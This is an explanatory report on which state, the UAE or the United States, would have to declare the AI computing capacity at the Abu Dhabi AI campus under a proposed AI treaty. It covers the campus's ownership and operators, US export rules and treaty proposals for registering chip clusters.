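# Who would declare the computing capacity at the Abu Dhabi AI campus under an AI treaty

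## What is the Abu Dhabi AI campus, and what is a treaty declaration?

The UAE-US AI Campus is a planned complex of data centers in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with a capacity of 5 gigawatts at full size. An Emirati developer will construct the buildings, and American and Emirati companies will run AI chips in them. For example, an American company might run the servers in one data hall, a large building full of servers, while an Emirati company runs those in the hall next door. Both halls might draw electricity from the same substation and chilled water from the same cooling plant. If a treaty required its member states to report every large group of AI chips, the UAE could report both halls because they stand on its territory. The United States could report the American company's hall because the company has its headquarters in the United States. If each government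 reported one hall, an inspector checking either report against the electricity supply would find a single substation feeding both.

The campus is real and under construction, but the two halls and the treaty are invented examples. No AI treaty of this kind exists, and neither the American nor the Emirati government has proposed one for this campus. Researchers have published proposals for treaties that would require such reports.

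### The campus as announced

The UAE and US presidents unveiled the project on May 15, 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit to Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5 GW campus on 10 square miles (26 square kilometers), with nuclear, solar and gas power and a science park. The industry measures data centers by electrical power because power limits how many chips can run. The full campus could draw as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

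G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is to build the campus. The announcement is less clear about who will run it. According to the main text, several US companies will help operate the campus "in partnership," but in the same release Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, promised that "American companies will operate the data centers." Only US hyperscalers (companies such as Microsoft and Oracle that run very large cloud data centers) and approved cloud providers are to use the computing capacity. Anyone drafting a declaration would have to establish what "in partnership" means for each data hall, because the ownership and use of the campus are more mixed than Lutnick's statement suggests.

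The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster, meaning a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one task. G42, the American firms OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, and Japan's SoftBank announced it a week later. According to their joint release, relayed in *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (Ali, 2025), G42 builds the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, is responsible for the construction. In October 2025, G42 expected to finish the whole gigawatt in three years, and Khazna was working on the first of five phases, according to *Stargate UAE progress* (The National, 2025).

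The research group Epoch AI, which tracks large data centers through satellite images and company disclosures, is somewhat more optimistic. Its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* gives a median estimate of January 2028 for the full gigawatt and puts the capital cost at $37.9 billion. Its projections also show that a treaty requiring declarations in megawatts (MW), but not in chips, would miss much of the growth in computing power. Epoch AI measures computing power in multiples of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The first 200 MW would hold the equivalent of about 253,000 of these chips, and the full 1,000 MW about 2,021,000. Electrical power grows fivefold between those two points, while computing power grows eightfold.

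### How much was running by December 2026

In the latest public accounts, from October and November 2026, the first halls had yet to open. OpenAI promised 200 MW in 2026 in *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published in May 2025. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported in October 2025 that this first fifth of the cluster was on schedule. By December, the target had narrowed to the third quarter of 2026, according to Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). At the end of October 2026, after that quarter had passed, G42 still expected the first 200 MW within the year but had given no specific date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services as Abu Dhabi*.

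Epoch AI's entry, updated on November 23, 2026, lists the current capacity as 0 MW, but the newest satellite image behind that figure is from November 16, 2025. It shows two partly finished buildings and no clear sign of others. Epoch AI projects the first 200 MW for December 1, 2026, based on that image and a comparison with a similar data center in Ajman, a smaller emirate to the northeast. The Ajman data center was itself running more than a year late.

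The Emirati government has published a larger number. In June 2026 the UAE Embassy announced in *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026) that the first 500 MW of the campus would come online by the end of the year. Its later web page, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, repeats the figure. The 200 MW figure may refer to Stargate UAE and the 500 MW figure to the whole campus, including halls for other companies, but the embassy has not said so, and earlier Emirati statements fit that explanation badly. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) gives 200 MW as the planned figure for the campus as a whole. So does an Emirati statement from a year after the ground-breaking, quoted in Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. The 500 MW figure appeared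 within weeks of that statement.

The 200 MW figure is better supported than the embassy's. OpenAI and G42 both use it, and it matches the two buildings of about 100 MW each in the satellite image. Epoch AI estimates that such a building takes about a year and a half to build, so one begun after November 2025 would be unlikely to open before the middle of 2027. The embassy's figure could still be right if G42 has been building elsewhere on the campus, outside the cluster that Epoch AI tracks. Neither figure is for capacity already in service.

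### The war and the redesign

The campus may also end up different from the one the two presidents unveiled. In February 2026 war broke out between Iran and the United States and Israel, and Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and a third in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location.

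These events led Emirati officials to rethink the plan, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. Reuters spoke to six people familiar with the matter, including a US official and a Western diplomat. Four expected a network of data centers across the UAE instead of the single 10-square-mile campus. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Sources also described missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. Two sources confirmed that the present site, whose location had not been public, is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi, where US troops are stationed.

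G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. This is compatible with the Reuters report, whose sources expected the first phase to go ahead at its current site, with some added protection, and only the later phases to move. The Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah likewise reported, in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), that state-backed companies had kept building through the war after taking steps to protect their workers. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan for the redesign, and all its sources spoke anonymously, so the dispersed campus is best treated as likely but unsettled.

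The redesign would affect how the computing capacity is declared and verified under a treaty. States usually declare facilities place by place, so one campus with common services might count as a single place, while halls in several emirates would need several entries. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes satellite images as one way of verifying future AI agreements, but underground halls would be harder to check this way. Images of a hall inside a mountain would show little more than its entrance, its power lines and perhaps its cooling equipment. A declaration also normally includes the location of each facility, and a government whose data centers have been on another country's target list will want to know who can see those locations.

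### What a declaration is for

In arms control, a declaration is a state's formal report to a treaty body or to its treaty partners. It lists the facilities or activities that the treaty covers. The declarant is the state that must submit the report and is responsible for any errors in it.

A declaration gives inspectors a baseline. Suppose a state declares a hall with 40,000 AI chips, and inspectors visit and count 46,000. The extra 6,000 are a violation because the state didn't declare them, so the inspectors don't need to find out what they were used for. If a satellite image then shows a second hall that the state never declared, everything in it that the treaty covers is also a violation. Without the declaration, inspectors would have to show that the chips were doing forbidden work before they could accuse the state of anything. That is far harder, because a rack of servers looks the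 same from outside whatever it is computing. Treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear material and missiles all use declarations in this way.

The shortcut works only if it is clear who had to list what. In the example of the two neighboring halls, the UAE and the United States might both declare the American company's hall, the UAE because the hall is on its territory and the United States because the company is American. The treaty body would then count the same chips twice. If each government instead left the declaration to the other, inspectors would find a hall full of undeclared chips, and each government could plausibly blame the other. The second mistake is worse because it gives a state that wants to hide chips a ready excuse.

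The host state is the state where a facility stands, here the UAE. The home state is the state where the facility's operator has its headquarters, so for an American operator it is the United States. The operator is the company that runs the servers in a hall and decides which work they do. It may be separate from the developer, which builds and owns the buildings and their utilities, and from the end user, whose work runs on the servers. If G42 operated a hall, the UAE would be both host state and home state, and there would be little doubt about who should declare the hall's capacity.

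### The state's duty and the company's duty

None of these companies could be a declarant, because a treaty binds the states that join it, and companies such as Oracle and G42 cannot join. A government can use its own laws, licenses or contracts to make a company report how many chips a hall holds, how much power they draw and who rents them, and then include the data in its declaration. If Oracle miscounted, it would face whatever penalty the law or contract provided, and the declarant would have to answer to the other states for the wrong number. A treaty could therefore oblige the UAE to declare a hall whose chip count only an American company knows, and the UAE would need some legal power over that company to declare the hall properly.

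Companies can also supply such data without a treaty, and some of this is already happening in the UAE. Al Otaiba's May 2025 statement described a "Regulated Technology Environment," a set of security rules for approved Emirati organizations that acquire controlled American technology. The rules involve regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. G42 has since gone further with a pilot system called the Common Operating Picture. According to the UAE Embassy, it gives American partners a live view of the US-made AI chips in the country and uses cryptography to track the work that runs on them. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called it "a voluntary framework."

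Much of what the pilot is meant to record would help an inspector check a declaration, including which chips are in the UAE, who uses them, and for what. But the pilot does not require either state to report to the other, and a wrong entry would not breach a treaty. An Emirati company running chips in the UAE gives its information to American partners, which a treaty drafter might not expect. If the pilot grew to cover the whole campus, the United States could end up with detailed records of halls that the UAE, as host state, might have to declare.

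## Who owns, runs and uses each part of the campus?

To declare a hall, a government would need to know which companies own the building, which run the servers and which use the computing power. The Abu Dhabi campus is often described as 80 percent American and 20 percent Emirati. Those figures come from press reports on a draft deal about chip imports. The two governments' published texts contain no such split or any other.

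### Where the 80/20 split comes from

The public version of the May 2025 agreement, the US Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long. The United States promises closer technology cooperation, including the first 1 GW data center, and both governments promise a working group within 30 days. The text does not specify which companies get how much of the campus.

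The US Department of Commerce's release for the unveiling reserves the computing resources for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers," but only in part of a sentence about customer checks. It doesn't specify how many gigawatts each group would get, who approves cloud providers, or whether they have to be American. Core42, G42's cloud company, could presumably win approval and run several halls without contradicting that wording.

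The 80/20 numbers appeared in the same week. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025), in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, reported for Bloomberg that the UAE might import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers in the UAE. Freifeld, in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, reported the same figures for Reuters from two sources, putting G42's share at 100,000 chips a year, and added that the deal might run until 2030. All these sources spoke anonymously about a draft, and both reports warned that the terms could change. One of Freifeld's sources said a working group would decide later what counts as an advanced AI chip, so it was not yet settled which chips the figures covered.

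Parts of the draft may have survived. In September 2026 TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* still described a partnership that permits up to 500,000 chips a year. But the official quantity made public for G42 is about a third of G42's share for one year under the draft. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, from November 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. The first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy, which gives neither the number of chips nor the recipient.

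Even a final version of the draft would not describe the campus itself, because the draft covered chips for the whole country and American companies have data centers elsewhere in the UAE. A share of chips is also hard to convert into a share of power. Bloomberg's sources expected G42's fifth of the chips to total 1 million to 1.5 million H100 equivalents over the life of the deal. In Epoch AI's projections for Stargate UAE, a megawatt supports about 1,265 H100 equivalents in the first phase and about 2,020 on average once the cluster is complete. At those densities, G42's chips would need roughly 0.5 to 1.2 GW. If G42 put all of them on the campus, they would use 10 to 24 percent of its 5 GW.

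Stargate UAE's share of the campus adds to the confusion because it is also 20 percent, or 1 of the 5 GW, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025). American companies are supposed to run that part of the campus, whereas the 20 percent in the draft deal was G42's share of the chips.

### Six layers of ownership and control

The campus can usefully be divided into six layers: the land, the buildings, the utilities, the chips, server operation and the end users. A single hall can be Emirati in some layers and American in others. For example, it might stand on Emirati land in a Khazna building and hold chips that G42 bought, Oracle runs and OpenAI uses. The companies in each layer also have different information. The owner of the chips should know how many there are, the operator knows what they are computing, and whoever runs the substation has the electricity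 readings.

The table below shows who owns, runs and uses Stargate UAE, the rest of the campus, and two other blocks of computing capacity that people may associate with the campus. "Probably" and "presumably" mark inferences from the public evidence.

| Layer | Stargate UAE (1 GW) | Rest of the campus (4 GW) | Microsoft's capacity in Khazna buildings | Core42's own cloud in the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
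| On the campus? | Yes | Yes, unless the redesign moves it | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Land | Owner unconfirmed | Owner unconfirmed | Owner unconfirmed | Owner unconfirmed |
| Buildings | G42 builds through Khazna, which presumably owns them | G42 to build | Khazna | Unconfirmed |
| Utilities | South Korea to help build the power grid; owner unconfirmed | Owner unconfirmed | Owner unconfirmed | Owner unconfirmed |
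| Chips | Probably G42 for at least part of the first 200 MW | Unknown | Unconfirmed | Probably G42 or Core42 |
| Operation of servers | OpenAI and Oracle; division of work unknown | No tenants signed as of September 2025 | Presumably Microsoft | Core42 |
| End users | OpenAI and its customers; possibly G42's customers | Unknown; possibly foreign governments | Presumably Microsoft and its cloud customers | Unconfirmed |

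The lower layers are mostly Emirati, but the utilities may involve a third country. In November 2025 South Korea agreed to supply energy infrastructure to Stargate UAE and help build its power grid, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025). South Korea is already a partner in the UAE's nuclear power program. It may not own the grid it helps build, however, and the announcements don't identify the company that will own the substations and cooling plants, which an inspector would need to know to request meter readings.

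### Who owns the chips at Stargate UAE

The best evidence suggests that G42 owns the chips in the first phase of the campus. The Commerce Department named G42 as the buyer of the 35,000 chips, and Semafor reported that G42 needed them for that phase. In January 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 MW of Stargate online, according to TNW. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state, has also mentioned clusters in the UAE "used and owned by G42," but he did not name Stargate.

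None of this proves that G42 will keep the chips. In its release on the export approval, G42 (2025) described Stargate UAE as a cluster "being built by G42 for OpenAI" in partnership with Oracle and others. That wording is consistent with G42 either keeping the servers and leasing them to the American operators or selling them once they are installed.

G42's 35,000 chips may not fill the first 200 MW. Under the draft deal, G42 would have bought 300,000 chips over three years, which Bloomberg's sources equated with 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. Each chip would then be worth between 3.3 and 5 H100s, and 35,000 of them between 117,000 and 175,000. That is roughly half to two-thirds of the 253,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects in the first 200 MW. The comparison is loose because the draft covered several generations of chips and the Commerce Department did not define what counts as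 one chip. If the gap is real, either G42 has obtained more chips since, or it has left space for chips that someone else owns. In the second case, a declaration would have to list two owners for a cluster that the companies have announced as one.

### Who runs the servers

Stargate UAE has two announced operators, OpenAI and Oracle, and the companies have not explained how they divide the work. Oracle might keep the machines running while OpenAI chooses the computing jobs, which would split the operator's role between them. This would make little difference to which country counts as the operator's home state, because both companies have their headquarters in the United States, but anyone collecting the records would have to ask Oracle about the servers and OpenAI about the jobs.

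G42 may be a third operator. Semafor wrote that G42 would use its 35,000 chips to process data for hyperscalers, developers of AI agents, and users in energy, health care and geospatial analytics. That sounds like a cloud provider with its own customers, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI and Oracle running the cluster. G42 may keep part of the first 200 MW for itself, or the article may have combined G42's plans for Stargate with its plans for the rest of the campus. The joint announcement of the cluster is the better source on who operates it, because the companies wrote it together. Still, a treaty drafter should not assume that every rack inside Stargate UAE has an American operator.

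The other 4 GW are even less certain. In September 2025 G42 was negotiating with Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, a person with direct knowledge of the talks told Semafor. Google and Microsoft were the furthest along, but none of the companies had signed.

Semafor's article describes these companies both as future "tenants" and as buyers of computing capacity, and the operator would differ between the two arrangements. A tenant rents an empty hall and installs its own servers. If Microsoft did that, it would be the operator and the United States would be the home state. A buyer of capacity pays for computing time on servers that somebody else runs. If Microsoft bought time on G42's servers, G42 would be the operator, even if the building carried Microsoft's name. Semafor's own comment that American customers would "consume and sell that computing power from a G42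 facility" fits the second arrangement better.

The end users may come from well beyond the two countries. The companies expect demand from sectors including health care, finance, energy and transportation, according to Inc. Arabia. G42 also wants to host "digital embassies," in which foreign governments would keep their data in the UAE to protect it from disasters and cybercrime. A hall could therefore contain an American operator's servers, an Emirati company's chips and data from a third country's government.

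### Capacity that may lie outside the campus

Microsoft is the hardest American company to classify. It invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on the board. It also has capacity in UAE buildings belonging to Khazna, a G42 company, so it partly owns its landlord's group. It is unconfirmed whether any of those buildings are on the campus. If they aren't, adding Microsoft's capacity to Stargate's would overstate the size of the campus and misstate how much of it is American.

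Outsiders also can't tell from Oracle's announcements whether a new hall belongs to the campus or to another site in the UAE. Oracle is opening more data centers in the country but is wary of publishing their locations after Iran targeted several in the Gulf, according to Nagraj (2026), in *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*. Companies have good reasons to keep locations secret, but totals compiled from press releases will be unreliable for some time as a result.

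Core42 runs servers, often in buildings that another company built. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, gives two examples from the United States: a 10 MW data center in Fort Worth, Texas, and a 70 MW campus in upstate New York built by the American company TeraWulf. These sites reverse the Abu Dhabi arrangement, with an Emirati company operating on American territory. Any rule that made the operator's home state responsible in Abu Dhabi would also make the UAE responsible for Core42's servers in Texas and New York.

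### How US export law already sorts the users

A US rule lists who may freely receive AI chips in the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, wrote the rule, which took effect on July 10, 2026. It appears in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*.

Companies normally need a US license to send advanced AI chips to the UAE or to transfer them within the country. The rule removes this requirement if the "ultimate consignee" and all "end users" are on the approved list. In US export law, the ultimate consignee is the main party abroad that receives the goods, and an end user is a party abroad that receives and ultimately uses them. The list, called Supplement No. 8, has three parts:

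- Emirati government agencies, including the defense ministry and the armed forces. State-owned corporations do not count as government, and neither do the agencies' contractors.
- G42 and Core42, until April 6, 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The list of permitted recipients is wider than the promise of May 2025, and even the Emirati armed forces may receive the chips. This does not contradict the promise, because the rule applies to the whole country, not just the campus. The rule also sets no quota. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reported in the Italian daily Il Foglio that G42 can buy without limit while its approval lasts. If the two governments did agree privately to give G42 only a fifth of the chips, this rule would not enforce that limit.

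Khazna, which is supposed to build the campus, is not on the list. G42's entry names one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology, whereas the American entries cover subsidiaries in general. G42 could argue that the word "including" in its entry means that Khazna is covered too. The more natural reading is that Khazna may build and own a hall but needs a license to receive the chips for it. The same applies to MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company and a partner in Stargate. BIS says it intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, which implies that MGX still needs licenses.

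Some hypothetical deliveries show how the test works. If Oracle's Emirati subsidiary receives 10,000 chips for a hall that only Oracle and OpenAI will use, the exporter needs no license. The exporter does need one if Khazna receives the same chips as ultimate consignee, or if SoftBank, another Stargate partner missing from the list, will be an end user. If an unlisted investment fund pays for the chips and Oracle's subsidiary receives them, the exporter needs no license, because the rule explicitly allows purchasers that are not on the list.

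Because of that last case, the list may not show who owns the chips. A fund could own every chip in a hall without appearing in Supplement No. 8, as long as an approved company received and used them.

The list is also a poor guide to whose work runs on the servers. The rule does not specify whether a customer who rents computing time over the internet is an end user of the chips. If a hospital used an OpenAI model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would clearly be using the chips, but the hospital would never receive any. In practice, the list comes closest to naming permitted operators. Critics of the rule fear that this gap could lead to G42's computing power being rented to China, according to Mattone. Combs (2026) reported in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the commentary on the rule as inaccurate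 and argued that the change would strengthen AI security. The approved companies are still subject to other US restrictions on end uses and end users.

### Whether G42 becomes an American company

G42's nationality may change. According to BIS's explanation of the rule, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply for new approval. Under the supplement's legal text, the authorization expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Mattone's summary, that G42 has to become American within nine months, omits the option of remaining Emirati and applying for approval. The commerce secretary would have 30 days to decide on an application after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. If the authorization expired, exporters would need a license for further shipments to G42, but the chips already installed would stay in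 place.

The reported size of a possible sale has grown over time. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). At the beginning of September, Bloomberg reported that G42 was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026). A day later, Bloomberg reported that executives had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW. Another option was to establish a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment on the talks, and Bloomberg's sources said no final decision had been made.

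A small sale of G42 shares would probably not be enough. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own shares in the company, alongside the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala and the UAE's ruling family, and BIS still classed G42 as UAE-based in July. A majority sale would be a much bigger step for a company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is both the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

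The rule also doesn't define "U.S. company," so G42 might qualify through the nationality of its majority owners, its place of incorporation or the location of its headquarters. It could sell 51 percent of its shares to American investors and keep its head office in Abu Dhabi, or register a new company in Delaware with Emirati owners and managers in Abu Dhabi. BIS could accept either arrangement as American, while a treaty that goes by headquarters could treat both as Emirati, which would affect who has to declare G42's halls. No deal appears to have been announced by early December 2026, four months before the approval lapses.

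## What would an AI treaty require to be declared?

Researchers have proposed treaties under which states would declare AI chips, clusters of chips, training runs, or everything that large data centers compute. The researchers mostly had the United States and China in mind, with each government responsible for the computing capacity in its own country. The Abu Dhabi campus doesn't fit that arrangement well because American companies will run servers on Emirati territory, and G42 may own the chips.

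### What the proposals would count

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed treaty text. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that considers artificial superintelligence a threat to human survival. Its 15 draft articles are written for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that AI chips perform, and require approval for smaller runs above 10²². A new technical body would collect the members' declarations.

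The draft's basic unit is the "covered chip cluster," any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are "physically co-located," if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together." Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own a covered cluster by accident. On the Abu Dhabi campus, a single modern server rack would qualify. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE at 253,000 H100 equivalents, almost 16,000 times the threshold.

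Each member state would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

A register of hardware cannot show what the chips do between updates. Under Scher and colleagues' timing assumptions for H100s, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 67 minutes. The draft therefore adds declarations of use. A state must report any training run above 10²² operations before it begins, along with the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. The technical body may also require a cluster's operator to declare its workloads, and may then rerun some of them to check whether the results match.

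In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argued for tracking chips through their supply chain instead of relying on the detection of secret data centers. Few companies make advanced chips, so their output is relatively easy to track, whereas a hidden data center may be hard to find. The individual building is also becoming a poor unit to declare, because distributed training lets separate data centers work on one model. Groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run.

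Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting" to check how known chips are used. A data center records what its chips have done and shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run. For example, 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm records for 700,000 of them, at most 20,000 are left for hidden work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole scheme on how AI chips are used, focusing on work that occupies thousands of them for several months. States would check that declarations of use are accurate and look for undeclared uses in both known and hidden data centers. Six "layers" of evidence would support these checks: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff,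 and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress on them.

G42 could presumably supply much of a register of the chips in Abu Dhabi, but declaring what the chips are used for would require information from OpenAI, which may regard its computing jobs as trade secrets.

### Who would declare a hall run by a foreign company

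The MIRI draft has no clause on capacity that one member state hosts and another member's company operates. Its wording on territory also varies. Article I requires each state to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions." Article V, which governs chips, omits "borders" and requires states to ensure that covered chip clusters (CCCs) "within their jurisdiction" are in declared facilities. It also requires "a register of their CCCs."

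A hall run by Oracle could fall under those words for either government. The UAE, as host state, has jurisdiction over the hall, and the United States, as Oracle's home state, has jurisdiction over some of what the company does abroad. "Their" clusters could mean the clusters on a state's soil, those its companies own, or those its companies run.

Other parts of the draft suggest that the host state would declare the capacity. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues have each country locate the clusters "within its borders" and have everyone with a covered cluster report it to the domestic authorities. When chips cross a border, the sending and receiving states must both coordinate custody and receipt with the technical body. If Nvidia chips went from the United States to Abu Dhabi, the UAE would be the receiving state no matter who ran the servers, and it would be odd for the UAE to then leave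 them off its register. The host-state reading is therefore the better one, but it rests on inference, and a government that wanted to avoid the duty could cite the word "jurisdiction" to argue against it.

The draft addresses work spread over several countries only in its article on restricted research. In its example, a company in one jurisdiction employs someone in a second who remotely operates chips in a third. Each state has to prevent the activity in its own jurisdiction. If the same approach applied to the register, the UAE and the United States would probably both list Oracle's hall, and the technical body would have to remove the duplicate.

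*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) comes closer to covering both states. It proposes an international agency to monitor national rules on the most advanced AI, and an agreement under which only compliant states could import the best chips. Each state's rules are meant to cover systems trained "within its territory, or by companies headquartered in its territory." An OpenAI training run in Abu Dhabi would take place in the UAE and be run by a company headquartered in the United States, so both governments would regulate it.

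Belfield proposes narrower reporting duties. American companies would notify the US government about large data centers in the United States and about large foreign computing jobs in data centers "owned by US companies." If G42 or Khazna owns the Stargate halls, a rule based on ownership might not cover them.

The summaries of the other two studies also do not say who would declare a hall run by a foreign operator. Baker and colleagues define "declared" as self-reported, and Scher and Thiergart refer to self-reports and physical inspections. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments could check on each other. In those two countries, the state hosting a hall will usually also be the operator's home state.

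### The US reporting proposal of 2024

The US government once planned to collect reports of this kind from its own companies. In September 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, if they acquired, developed or came into possession of a large computing cluster, or if they planned to do any of these in the next six months. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

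A large cluster had to have machines connected "transitively" by data center networking faster than 300 Gbit/s and a theoretical peak for AI training above 10²⁰ operations per second. "Transitively" means that indirect connections count, so if server A is linked to server B and B is linked to C, all three belong to the same cluster. The technical definition did not require the machines to share a building or an owner.

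The computing threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at 989 trillion operations per second each, the chip's rated speed with 16-bit numbers. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so about 51,000 would reach the threshold. BIS did not specify a number format, so it would have been open to dispute whether a cluster of 80,000 H100s met the threshold. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by defining an H100 equivalent at 16 bits. Epoch AI projects that one 100 MW building at Stargate UAE would hold about 126,500 H100 equivalents, which would exceed the threshold in either format.

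Whether anyone had to report that building would have depended on the operator's legal form. The rule applied to American citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and entities organized under American law, "including foreign branches," so it would have covered an Abu Dhabi branch of Oracle. But the text does not mention foreign subsidiaries. A separate company that Oracle set up under Emirati law might not have had to report, although BIS could have argued that the American parent possessed the cluster.

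Under this test, a new G42 company in Delaware would have counted as American, but the existing Emirati company would have remained Emirati even if a majority of it had been sold.

The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. It was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. It rested on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries important to national defense. LawAI, a legal research group, expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that the executive order is no longer in force.

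The Commerce Department used computing capacity again in early 2026, when it drafted export licenses tiered by how much capacity a buyer planned. It withdrew the draft within weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The licenses would have governed chip shipments, whereas the 2024 proposal covered clusters a company already had.

### Two halls with 60,000 chips each

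Suppose a treaty requires states to declare any cluster of more than 100,000 AI chips, and an American and an Emirati operator each run 60,000 chips in adjoining halls. Each operator is below the threshold, but together they have 120,000.

What the halls can do together depends mainly on the network between them. Chips training one model each do part of the calculation and have to exchange results repeatedly. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and the halls exchange a two-byte correction for each parameter after every step, or 16,000 gigabits in total. A 25 Gbit/s link would take almost 11 minutes to carry that, a 300 Gbit/s link 53 seconds, and a bundle of links totaling 16,000 Gbit/s one second. With the slowest link, the chips would spend most of their time waiting, whereas the bundle would let all 120,000 work almost as a single cluster.

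Whether the two halls form one cluster depends on the connection between them, not on who owns them. If one company bought both halls but did not add a fast connection, it would still have two clusters of 60,000 chips each. Two separate operators could lay fiber between the halls and train a model together much faster than either could alone.

The table shows what the treaty would capture under different units, assuming that each hall is a separate building.

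| What the threshold applies to | Two operators, no fast link | Two operators, fast link | One operator, no fast link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each building | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Each operator's total holding | Nothing | Nothing | 120,000 chips |
| Each networked cluster | Nothing | 120,000 chips | Nothing |
| The whole site | 120,000 chips | 120,000 chips | 120,000 chips |

A treaty could apply its reporting threshold to each building, each operator or the whole site. Buildings are the easiest to see from a satellite, but counting them separately would miss the links between halls. Operators always know how much capacity they hold, but two cooperating companies could each stay below the threshold indefinitely. Counting the whole site would capture the linked halls but also include many unrelated ones, and the treaty would need to define where the site ends. That could be difficult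 if the redesign spreads the campus across several emirates. A treaty could also drop the threshold and count every chip, but universities and small companies would then have to report too.

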